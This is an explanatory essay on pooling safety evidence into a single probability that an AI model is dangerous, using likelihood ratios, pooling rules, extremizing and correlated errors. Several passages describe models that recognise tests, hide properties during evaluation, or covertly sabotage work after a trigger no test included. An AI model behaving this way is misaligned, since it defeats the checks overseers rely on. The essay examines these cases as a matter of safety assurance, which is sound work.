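# Combining independent lines of AI safety evidence into one risk estimate

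## Four kinds of safety evidence and the problem of one number

A company deciding whether to release a new general-purpose AI model it has trained usually has several kinds of safety evidence. In a hypothetical case, four kinds are all favourable. The model passed its evaluations, which are standardised tests for dangerous skills and behaviour. A red team, a group assigned to attack the model and make it misbehave, got nothing seriously harmful out of it. Researchers who examined the model's internal workings found no trace of hidden aims. The incident record, which covers earlier models of the same family and a period of limited use, contains no serious harm. Each result is reassuring by itself. The people deciding on release need to know how reassuring the four results are together, and they often want the answer as a single probability that the model is dangerous.

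Developers have begun to set out such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case applies. In the paper's sketch of a case for a current AI system, the objective is a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. The developer writes the case, a reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator decides. All of them presume the system is unsafe until someone convinces them otherwise.

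Safety cases come from engineering. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which argues that AI developers have borrowed the name but left out much of the practice. Aircraft makers call an engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and testing is only one of many steps. AI safety cases, the paper objects, tend to infer safety from the developer's failure to find problems at the point of release. All four results in the release decision above are failures to find problems, and each is weaker evidence of safety if the search was unlikely to find a problem that existed.

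### What each line of evidence observes and misses

A line of evidence is a body of findings that bears on a safety claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts such findings into families, including empirical evidence, mechanistic evidence and field data. AI developers depend heavily on such evidence because they train a model and then discover what it can do, rather than designing its capabilities in advance.

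Evaluations give every model the same tasks, so a developer can repeat them and compare scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) describes three limitations. Test conditions differ from real use, and a test stops distinguishing between models once most of them score near the top. Models also increasingly recognise some tasks as tests, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and behave differently on them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measured the first limitation by comparing two widely used sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. However, the queries were ordinary traffic rather than attacks, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare with.

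Red-teamers can adapt their inputs to the model they are testing, follow up near misses and look for its worst behaviour. What they find depends on who they are, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low, since teams with little access or time often miss bugs. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describing red-teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can prepare the ground for quantitative tests.

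Evaluations and red-teaming share a limitation because both record behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. They accept behavioural tests as sufficient to show that a capability is present, but not to show that a hidden objective is absent.

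Interpretability research tries to avoid this problem by studying the computations inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, which caught 95–99% of deceptive responses in concealment scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a gap between what models can do and what researchers understand of how they do it, and they expect it may widen as models grow. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of purpose-built models, found that when a model explained its own behaviour faithfully, questioning it predicted what it would do at least as well as any method that examined its internals. Internal access helped only where a method isolated the features that drove the decision. A clean interpretability result therefore means that researchers using particular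 tools found nothing in the parts of the network they examined, and the developer may know little about the rest.

The incident record comes from real use, so it can include harms that no tester thought of, but only if someone notices and reports them. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a draft safety case for cyber misuse that relied on monitors detecting every novel attack within a day. They thought doubt about that claim would probably remain, because attackers sometimes exploit flaws undetected for long periods and work to stay hidden. The record also describes past models in past uses, and a new model may have abilities its predecessors lacked.

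### Odds and likelihood ratios

Whether a clean result is reassuring depends on how often a dangerous model would produce it too. Probability theory has a compact way of keeping track of this. The calculation starts from the base rate, or prior: the probability that the model has the dangerous property before anyone counts the evidence in question. The next step is to rewrite that probability as odds, the probability divided by its complement. A 10% chance becomes 0.10/0.90, or odds of 1 to 9. The evidence enters as a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the result is if the model is dangerous, divided by how probable it is if the model is safe. Then

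new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

and dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds gives a probability again. (Analysts often work with the logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, because multiplication then becomes addition.) A ratio of 1/5 cuts the odds of danger to a fifth. A ratio of 1 leaves them where they were, however impressive the test looked.

Kaur works out the ratio for a set of *n* prompts that produces no harmful output. Suppose an unacceptable model gives a harmful answer to a fraction *p* of prompts and an acceptable model to half that fraction. The ratio is

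[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts and *p* at 1%, this comes to about 1/14, which is substantial evidence of safety. With *p* at 0.1% it is 0.77, and the odds hardly change. Passing a given number of prompts without a failure is therefore weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. Even these figures overstate the evidence, because the formula treats every prompt as an independent trial and real test sets contain groups of near-identical prompts. If each group has 25 members and the correlation within it is a modest 0.1, Kaur's approximate correction reduces the 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 150 independent ones.

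For red-teaming, the ratio depends on how much an attack's success rate differs between dangerous and safe models. In Kaur's example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so the ratio when it fails is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of both has a ratio of 1 when it fails, so a high success rate alone doesn't show how much evidence a failure provides. When counting trials, a hundred attempts by an expert who learns from each one count as a single trial.

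### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the dangerous property is a tendency to covertly sabotage users' work, and the developer gives it a prior probability of 10%. The table shows the likelihood ratio for each of the four clean results. All these numbers are invented, and the later calculations use the same ones. Each row updates the prior odds of 1 to 9 using that row's result alone.

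| Clean result | Likelihood ratio | Odds of danger afterwards | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 1/5 | 1 to 45 | 2.2% |
| Red-teaming | 1/4 | 1 to 36 | 2.7% |
| Interpretability | 1/2 | 1 to 18 | 5.3% |
| Incident record | 1/3 | 1 to 27 | 3.6% |

For the evaluations, 1/9 × 1/5 = 1/45, and odds of 1 to 45 are a probability of 1/46, or 2.2%.

The ratios are invented but not unrealistic. By Kaur's formula, a clean evaluation has a ratio of 1/5 with about 320 independent prompts if *p* is 1%, or about 3,200 if *p* is 0.1%. A failed red-team campaign has a ratio of 1/4 if it would have succeeded against 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. Taken at face value, the probe results above would justify a ratio of about 1/20 for a clean reading, since 5% of deceptive responses and 99% of honest ones read as clean. The interpretability ratio is deliberately weaker, at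 1/2, to allow for the chance that a probe that works in constructed scenarios misses real deception.

We can keep multiplying, using the odds from one row as the prior for the next, only if the results are conditionally independent. This means that once we know whether a model is dangerous, knowing one result doesn't help us predict another. The results may still be correlated across all models, since danger tends to worsen every one of them, but they must be independent among dangerous models and among safe models. Suppose twenty of a hundred dangerous models pass the evaluations. The condition holds for the dangerous group if the red team would miss the same share of those twenty as of the other eighty. But if the twenty passed because they could tell they were being tested, they will probably get past the red team too, and its clean result adds little. Barrett and colleagues give the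 general rule that a second piece of evidence strengthens a claim most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone, but unsurprising if the claim is also true.

People who assess real safety cases are wary of putting numbers on such evidence. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. For each body of evidence, they asked whether they would expect it more if the claim were true than if it were false, which is the comparison a likelihood ratio expresses as a number. Their main findings used verbal grades instead of ratios, because the inputs would be highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They judged that the test results gave moderate support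 to the narrow claim that the model did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, and only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment.

### The risk, and confidence in the argument about the risk

A low estimate of the probability of harm can rest on a bad argument, so the estimate is separate from confidence in the argument behind it. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun all day, and such predictions have failed one time in twenty, the forecaster can be 95% confident in this one. That figure describes how reliable the forecasting is. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) give an example with both kinds of number in *Assurance 2.0*, a method for building and judging safety cases: "95% confidence that the reliability is better than three nines". Three nines, or 99.9%, refers to the system's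 reliability, and the 95% measures belief in the argument about it.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to bring the two together. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose the estimated chance of catastrophe in a report is one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Those two chances multiply to one in a million, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times the report's. The correction matters most when the stated risk is tiny. A one-in-a-thousand chance of error would barely change the 2.2% in the table, but that figure depends on 1/5 being the right ratio for the evaluations, and few developers could claim to be 99.9% sure of that.

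Confidence in a conclusion also depends on whether it needs all of its supporting claims or only one of them. In the cyber misuse case, Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence in the fragment's conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. If the components are independent, 95% confidence in each would give only 70% confidence in the conclusion. Ord and colleagues describe the opposite arrangement in the safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Physicists argued that any black hole it made would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, they had a second argument based on electric charge. If that failed too, the survival of very dense stars showed that such black holes must grow too slowly to threaten the Earth. The conclusion fails only if all three arguments do.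 If each had a 10% chance of error (an invented figure) and the errors were independent, that would happen one time in a thousand. A conclusion that needed all three arguments to be correct would fail 27% of the time.

The developer with four clean results hopes to be in the collider's position, with four separate reasons to think that the model is safe. But each reason depends on several assumptions. The evaluations count only if the prompts resemble real use, the scoring is right, and the model is not hiding anything. The red-team result also depends on that last assumption.

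## Theory of pooling: averaging, multiplying and extremizing

Suppose the developer gives each of the four clean results to a separate team. Every team starts from the 10% prior, studies its own result and reports a probability that the model is dangerous: 2.2% from the evaluations, 2.7% from red-teaming, 5.3% from interpretability and 3.6% from the incident record. Statisticians call combining such reports "pooling", and the standard rules give results from 0.09% to 3.4% here. The right answer depends mostly on how much evidence the teams have in common, and nobody can tell that from the four probabilities alone.

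### Averaging the probabilities

The simplest rule is the linear pool, a weighted average of the probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the four reports pool to 3.4%. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, trace the rule to a 1961 paper by Stone and describe the equally weighted version as the most popular way to combine experts' forecasts.

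Averaging is exactly right when one of several sources has the correct model of the problem and nobody knows which. Each source's weight is then the probability that its model is correct. Ord and colleagues use a linear pool of this kind for an argument that may be flawed, weighting its estimate by the probability that the argument is sound.

The four teams are in a different situation, since all of them may be right about the evidence they studied. The risk estimate from the evaluations alone is 2.2%. Averaging in three other reassuring results raises it to 3.4%, which cannot be right if each of those results is further evidence of safety. Changing the weights doesn't help, because an average always lies between its lowest and highest inputs.

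### Averaging the log-odds

The logarithmic pool applies the same weights to log-odds:

log-odds(p) = w₁ log-odds(p₁) + … + wₙ log-odds(pₙ)

This amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds. The teams' odds are 1 to 45, 1 to 36, 1 to 18 and 1 to 27, and their geometric mean is about 1 to 30, a probability of 3.2%.

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, favors working in log-odds because updating on evidence is addition on that scale, and the amount added measures the strength of the evidence. If all the sources started from the same prior, the logarithmic pool is the opinion of an imaginary expert who started from that prior and saw one piece of evidence of average strength. In the example, that evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 1/3.3.

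The two pools differ more when a source is nearly certain. In Neyman's illustration, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing and gives that bed a probability of 0.04%, splitting the rest evenly between the other two. A second expert does the same with the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed. The logarithmic pool gives that bed 94.6%, while the linear pool leaves it at 49.98%.

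This sensitivity is a weakness if the near-certainty is unjustified, because one overconfident team could bring the whole estimate below a release threshold. If the interpretability team had reported 0.01% instead of 5.3%, the linear pool would have fallen from 3.4% to 2.1%, but the logarithmic pool would have fallen from 3.2% to 0.7%.

A formal argument also supports the logarithmic pool. A group can pool its opinions and then update on new evidence, or its members can update first and pool afterwards. Pooling rules that give the same result either way are called externally Bayesian, following Madansky. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) gives conditions under which such a rule must be a geometric average.

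When estimates are averaged, the result can depend on whether reviewers update on new evidence before or after averaging. For example, one hypothetical reviewer puts the risk at 20% and another at 80%, and then both learn of an incident that is four times as likely if the model is dangerous. If they average first, they get 50%, and the incident raises it to 80%. If they update first, they reach 50% and 94%, which average to 72%. The logarithmic pool gives 80% in either order, but only because its weights add up to 1. If each reviewer had a weight of 1, updating first would count the incident twice.

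### Multiplying the evidence

Bayesian multiplication uses every team's evidence in full, by carrying the update through all four results:

1/9 × 1/5 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/1080

That is a probability of 0.09%, and it is correct if the four results are conditionally independent. Someone who has only the teams' probabilities can recover the likelihood ratios by dividing each team's odds by the prior odds.

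In 1982 Robert Bordley published a multiplicative rule that includes both this calculation and the logarithmic pool:

odds / prior odds = (odds₁ / prior odds)^w₁ × … × (oddsₙ / prior odds)^wₙ

Neyman calls this form, in which the weights no longer have to add up to 1, the generalized logarithmic pool. Giving each of the four teams a weight of 1/4 produces the ordinary logarithmic pool, at 3.2%, and giving each a weight of 1 produces full multiplication, at 0.09%. Choosing between averaging and multiplying therefore means choosing one number, the total weight. A total of 1 is right if all four teams saw the same evidence, and a total of 4 if their evidence was conditionally independent. Raising the total above 1 extremizes the logarithmic pool, moving the pooled probability further from the base rate.

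### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that rain falls on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that averaging calibrated forecasts does not give another calibrated forecast. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) summarises their result as showing that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and too close to the base rate.

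The correct pooled estimate depends on whether forecasters saw the same evidence, as an example from *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) shows. Someone draws a coin at random from a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is the two-headed one. The prior is 1/2. A forecaster who sees the coin land heads once should say 2/3, because heads is twice as likely from the two-headed coin. If both forecasters saw the same flip, the pooled estimate should also be 2/3. If they saw separate flips that both landed heads, each flip doubles the prior odds of 1 to 1, giving odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 4/5.

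Now suppose the forecasters always see separate flips. When both flips land heads, their forecasts average 2/3, but the coin is two-headed four times out of five. When one lands heads and the other tails, the forecasts are 2/3 and 0, which average 1/3, although the coin is certainly fair. In both cases the average is too close to one half, even though each forecaster is calibrated.

A weighted average of calibrated forecasts can be calibrated only if the forecasts always agree. To prove this, let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a calibrated forecast X, the expected value of X × Y equals the expected value of X², because the event happens in a fraction X of the cases with that forecast. Let M be a weighted average of several calibrated forecasts. The expected value of M × Y is then the weighted average of their mean squares. If M were calibrated too, this would equal the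 mean of M². But the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares unless all the numbers are equal, so the two can match only if the forecasts always agree. The same inequality implies that outcomes vary with M more than one for one, so the best linear correction stretches M away from the base rate.

Satopää and Ungar extend the result beyond probabilities, for example to forecasts of economic growth. They also argue that the problem affects medians and other measures of the middle. If several forecasters each reach 0.9 from different evidence, the combined evidence should support a probability above 0.9, but every such measure gives 0.9. The logarithmic pool has the same limitation. In the coin example, it gives 2/3 when both forecasters say 2/3, whether they saw the same flip or different ones.

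### Two reasons for extremizing

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) separates two causes of underconfidence in pooled forecasts. The first is random error on a scale that stops at 0% and 100%. A judge who should say 2% can err upwards a long way but downwards only a little. Suppose one judge overstates the odds fivefold, saying 9.3%, and another understates them fivefold, saying 0.4%. Their average is 4.8%, more than double the right answer. Errors of this kind push an average of probabilities towards one half. Baron and colleagues note that the median avoids this effect, and arguably the mean of the log-odds does too. In this example, the mean of the log-odds converts back to exactly 2%.

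The second cause is that each forecaster knows other people have relevant information. A sensible person who has seen a quarter of the evidence stays fairly close to the starting point to allow for the rest. Once all four quarters are combined, that much caution is no longer justified. The excess caution affects the mean, the median and the mean log-odds alike. This is the cause that matters for the four safety teams, because each team's report reflects only one of the four results.

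Baron and colleagues found that a single type of transformation can roughly correct both effects, with different settings for the mean and the median. Comparing the mean with the median can help distinguish the effects, since random error distorts only the mean.

### How the right amount depends on overlap

Satopää and colleagues turn the second reason into a model. A large pool of small pieces of evidence determines whether an event happens: it happens if the pieces add up to a positive number. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces and reports the correct probability given that sum. Let δ be the share of the pool that each of *N* forecasters sees, λ the proportion of one forecaster's evidence that any other also has (the information overlap), and δ′ the share that the whole group has seen. The right extremizing factor then has a distribution centred on

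[*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)λ)] × √[(1 − δ) / (1 − δ′)]

The factor multiplies the forecasts' average on the probit scale, which comes from the normal distribution and behaves much like log-odds.

With complete overlap, the formula gives 1 and the average needs no correction. For four forecasters who have each seen a small, separate part of the pool, it gives about 4, which is close to adding up their evidence. The factor falls to 1.6 if the overlap is one half, and to less than 1.1 if it is 0.9. The square root raises the factor when the forecasters have together seen most of the pool. For example, if two forecasters have each seen a separate 40%, the formula gives about 3.5, because together they are missing much less information than either one allowed for.

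These values are only the centre of a wide distribution. The ideal correction in a particular case may be larger, smaller or even in the opposite direction. Satopää and colleagues prove that when forecasters have different amounts of information, extremizing the pooled forecast slightly is more likely to improve it than to damage it. Their model fixes the prior at one half, so it gives no exact factor for a base rate of 10%. They expect the right amount of extremizing to rise with the number of forecasters, their expertise and their diversity, and to fall when forecasters collaborate or share resources, both of which safety teams at the same company usually do.

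Even separate observations may not justify multiplication. Neyman describes a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip and forecast the next one. An expert who sees heads should say 2/3, just as in the basket example. If the two saw different flips and both landed heads, the right forecast is 3/4, but multiplying their odds would give 4/5. The flips are independent given the coin's bias, but multiplying requires them to be independent given the result of the next flip. If the next flip lands heads, the coin probably favours heads, so the two earlier flips tend to agree. A developer estimating the probability of a serious incident faces a similar problem when the tests measure an underlying tendency of the model. Two tests can be independent given that tendency and still overlap as evidence about the incident.

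### A factor for unknown overlap

The person pooling the forecasts rarely knows how much the experts' information overlaps. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, therefore looked for a factor that does reasonably well whatever the overlap is. In their set-up, the person pooling the forecasts chooses a rule, and an adversary then chooses how the experts' information fits together to make the rule do as badly as possible. They score a rule by how much it reduces squared error compared with reporting the prior, and measure this against the reduction that someone with all the experts' information would achieve.

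The adversary can only choose information for the experts that satisfies a condition called projective substitutes, which roughly means that each expert's information is less valuable the more one already knows. Without some condition, no rule can guarantee any improvement. Suppose two experts each see a random bit, and the event happens if the bits differ. Each expert can only report a probability of one half, although the two bits together determine whether the event happens. Safety evidence can have the same problem in a milder form. If a model causes harm only when it has both a dangerous skill and a motive to use it, and a different team studies each, learning about the skill makes information about the motive more valuable. Neyman and Roughgarden's guarantee doesn't cover that case. It better fits the running example, in which all four results bear on one tendency to sabotage.

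For *n* experts they recommend averaging the forecasts and then multiplying the average's distance from the prior by

d = *n*(√(3*n*² − 3*n* + 1) − 2) / (*n*² − *n* − 1)

The extremizing factor is 4(√37 − 2)/11, or about 1.48, for four experts. For two it is 1.29, and it approaches √3, or 1.73, as the number of experts grows. Under a weaker version of the condition, with four experts, trusting one at random guarantees 25% of the benchmark improvement, averaging guarantees 41%, and averaging followed by extremizing guarantees 49%. No rule that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 44%.

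The factor of 1.48 is modest because it is chosen without knowing how much the experts' information overlaps. For the same four forecasts, the ideal factor is 4 if the experts hold independent pieces of a sum and 1 if they all hold the same piece. A factor of 1.48 limits the error in both cases, but someone who knows the overlap can choose a better one.

The theorem is about averages of the forecast probabilities. In the safety example, the linear pool of 3.4% is 6.6 percentage points below the prior, and moving the estimate 1.48 times as far from the prior gives 0.24%. With five sources and the same average, the factor would be 1.53 and the estimate would be slightly below zero. Some forecasters apply the factor to log-odds instead, which always gives a valid probability, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover that version. Starting from the 10% base rate, this version gives odds of about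 1 to 53, or 1.8%.

Neither answer has strong theoretical support at such low probabilities. The theorem scores rules by squared error, which hardly distinguishes 0.24% from 1.8%, although the second is more than seven times the first and the gap could decide whether a model meets a release threshold. The 1.8% figure also implies that the four results together have a likelihood ratio of about 1/5.9, when the evaluations alone had a ratio of 1/5. Anyone who accepts 1.8% therefore needs a reason to think that the other three results overlap with the evaluations so much that they add almost nothing.

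### Measuring from the base rate

Many forecasters extremize by moving a probability away from 50%, towards the nearer end of the scale. Satopää and Ungar use the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days to show why this is a mistake. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have on balance seen signs of rain, so extremizing should raise the figure. Moving it away from 50% would lower it, towards the 20% they would have given with no information about tomorrow.

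In the safety example, extremizing the logarithmic pool by 1.48 from one half gives 0.6%, about a third of the 1.8% obtained by extremizing from the base rate. The difference comes from the prior rather than the evidence, because extremizing from one half also multiplies the prior's log-odds by 1.48, as if each team had discovered part of the prior independently. Four teams with no evidence would all report the prior of 10%, and this method would combine their reports into 3.7%.

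The error is more serious when the evidence points to higher risk. Suppose the four teams had found worrying signs and their logarithmic pool was 20%, twice the base rate. Extremizing from the base rate raises it to 27%, but extremizing from one half lowers it to 11%, almost back to the base rate.

One of Baron and colleagues' two reasons for extremizing does justify a push away from one half, because random error pulls an average of probabilities toward one half. But averaging log-odds largely removes that error. The other reason is that people who each hold only part of the evidence are cautious about moving away from the prior, so the correction should push the pooled estimate away from the prior instead. Extremizing from the prior also preserves external Bayesianity. If everyone learns of a new incident, the teams' log-odds and the base rate's log-odds all move by the same amount, and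 so do the pooled log-odds, whatever the total weight.

The table compares the rules on the running example.

| Rule | Total weight on the evidence | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | – | 3.4% |
| Logarithmic pool | 1 | 3.2% |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized by 1.48 from the 10% base rate | 1.48 | 1.8% |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized by 1.48 from one half | 1.48, and the same on the prior | 0.6% |
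| Full multiplication | 4 | 0.09% |

### When the inputs justify extremizing

The case for extremizing assumes that the inputs are calibrated judgements. If the teams are overconfident, their reports are already too far from the base rate, and a factor above 1 makes the error worse. It may then be better to move the pooled figure back towards the base rate, which is called antiextremizing. Lichtendahl and colleagues consider when each correction is appropriate. A weather forecaster can check calibration against thousands of days, but to do the same, a safety team that reports 2.2% would need a long series of comparable models and a way to find out which of them were really dangerous.

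The judgements also need to start near a common prior, and the person pooling them needs to know roughly what it was. If the red team privately began at 30% and the interpretability team at 3%, the distance of each team's estimate from 10% doesn't measure what that team learned. A gap between the two estimates may then come only from their different starting points.

Finally, each team needs evidence that the others lack. This condition fails if the interpretability researchers read the evaluation report before settling on a number, because the evaluations are then counted twice. It also fails, less visibly, if separate findings rest on a shared assumption. Four people who have discussed everything and agree on 3% should usually stay at 3%, even if agreeing makes them feel more confident.

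These conditions apply to people or teams who report final probabilities, not to a developer who has likelihood ratios for the separate results. Extremizing compensates for an average that uses only part of each source's evidence, but Bayes' rule already uses all of it. In the example, extremizing the average log-ratio by a factor of 4 gives the sum of the four log-ratios. Extremizing the multiplied result by a factor of 1.48 would reduce the estimated risk from 0.09% to 0.009% without any new evidence.

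If three reviewers read the same evaluation report and judge its likelihood ratio to be 1/3, 1/5 and 1/8, they disagree about a single piece of evidence. The geometric mean, about 1/5, is a reasonable compromise. Multiplying the three ratios would count the report three times, and extremizing their average would also overstate the evidence.

If two results overlap, their likelihood ratios should account for the overlap. The evaluations keep their ratio of 1/5, but the red team's ratio should describe how well its attacks separate dangerous from safe models among those that passed the evaluations. If that ratio is 1/2 instead of 1/4, the odds of danger after both results are 1 to 90 instead of 1 to 180. This method doesn't require choosing an extremizing factor.

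## Theory of dependence: what a shared assumption does to the estimate

Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives a 0.09% chance that the model is dangerous, provided that the results are conditionally independent. Real test results often depend on one another. If the evaluators and the red team took prompts from similar collections, for instance, their errors may be correlated, so that a model that gets past one is more likely to get past the other. Each extra result then adds some evidence, but less than it would alone. The problem is more serious when all four results rest on the same assumption, such as that the model behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. If that assumption is false, all four lose their value, and further results of the same kind cannot restore it.

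### Correlated errors

Suppose *n* sources estimate the same quantity, and each has an error with variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has an error variance of σ²/*n*. If every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the variance of their sum also includes *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r*σ² each. Dividing the total by *n*² gives

variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

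Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, asked how many independent sources would be equally precise. Setting the variance equal to σ²/*m* and solving for *m* gives the effective number of sources:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

If the errors of any two sources have a correlation *r* of 0.5, four sources are worth 1.6 independent ones, ten are worth 1.8 and a hundred are worth 1.98. The limit is 1/*r*, which here is 2, because each error has a part common to all the sources, with variance *r*σ², and a private part, with variance (1 − *r*)σ². As more sources are averaged, the private parts cancel but the common part remains. Clemen and Winkler also found that the value of one more source to a decision-maker can fall very quickly.

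*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same ceiling for AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' work and whose verdicts are either right or wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine such judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

People who study the same material also tend to agree. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual page sales from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, and other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 among experts in medicine, economics and sport. These figures can't go directly into the formula, because they describe the forecasts rather than the errors, and good forecasters agree partly because they are right. Averaging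 also gives too much weight to information everyone has seen, as Peker (2022) explains in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*.

A low correlation between experts can also be a bad sign. In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts agree more when they have similar information and weigh it in similar ways, and less when they are careless. Two reviewers who often disagree may have separate insights into an AI system, or one of them may be guessing.

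### The effective number as an extremizing factor

When errors are normally distributed, the effective number of sources is also the right extremizing factor. Suppose each test produces a score, with one average for dangerous models and another for safe ones. All the scores have variance σ², and within each group every pair has correlation *r*. For a single score *x*, the normal distribution gives

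log-likelihood ratio = (dangerous average − safe average) × (*x* − midpoint) / σ²

where the midpoint lies halfway between the two averages. Because the tests are interchangeable, their average score contains all the relevant evidence. To get the joint log-ratio, replace *x* with the average score and σ² with the variance of that average, which is σ²/*m*. The result is

joint log-ratio = *m* × average of the separate log-ratios

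The number *m* is therefore the total weight to give the pooled evidence, measured from the base rate. It is 1 if the errors are perfectly correlated and *n* if they are independent. The weights in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) have the same limits.

In the running example, raising the average likelihood ratio of 1/3.3 to the power 1.6 gives a joint ratio of about 1/6.8, so the odds of danger are 1 to 61, a probability of 1.6%. Other correlations give the following estimates.

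| Correlation between errors | Effective number of sources | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.09% |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.28% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.55% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2% |

A correlation of only 0.1 triples the estimate, and a developer with a few comparable models could not distinguish that correlation from zero. If applied to log-odds, the factor of 1.48 that Neyman and Roughgarden recommend for four experts would be correct for a correlation of about 0.56.

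All this assumes that the tests are equally good. If they aren't, the developer may learn nothing from adding the weaker test to the better one, even if the weaker test would be useful by itself. Suppose the average scores of dangerous and safe models are two standard deviations apart on one test and one standard deviation apart on another, and the tests' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Then, among models with the same score on the better test, dangerous and safe models have the same distribution of scores on the weaker one.

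The effective number describes the precision of an average, so it is a poor guide to how often every source will be wrong at once. Correlation affects that chance far more than it affects the precision. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports a simulation of advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If fourteen of them err independently, they are all wrong about one time in twenty million. If the normal variables that determine their errors have a correlation of 0.2, they are all wrong about one time in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, about one time in 66. When all fourteen agree, their verdicts alone don't show whether they are all right or all wrong.

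### The floor set by a shared assumption

A model might sabotage work only after an unusual trigger that no test included and no early user produced. It would pass the evaluations, reveal nothing to the red team and have a clean incident record. A probe might also find nothing, because the relevant computation never ran while researchers were watching. All four results rest on the assumption that the dangerous behaviour would have appeared under the conditions examined.

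Let *s* be the chance that this assumption fails if the model is dangerous. If it fails, the model's results look just as clean as a safe model's, so the four clean results have a joint likelihood ratio of 1. If it holds, suppose the results are conditionally independent and have their joint ratio of 1/120. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

joint likelihood ratio = *s* + (1 − *s*)/120

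More tests of the same kind, or cleaner results, can shrink the second term towards zero, but the ratio cannot fall below *s*. The last column of the table shows the limit the estimate approaches as the developer adds tests that rest on the same assumption.

| *s* | Joint likelihood ratio | Probability of danger after four tests | Limit with unlimited tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/120 | 0.09% | 0% |
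| 0.01 | 1/55 | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 0.05 | 1/17 | 0.64% | 0.55% |
| 0.2 | 1/4.8 | 2.24% | 2.17% |
| 0.5 | 1/2.0 | 5.30% | 5.26% |

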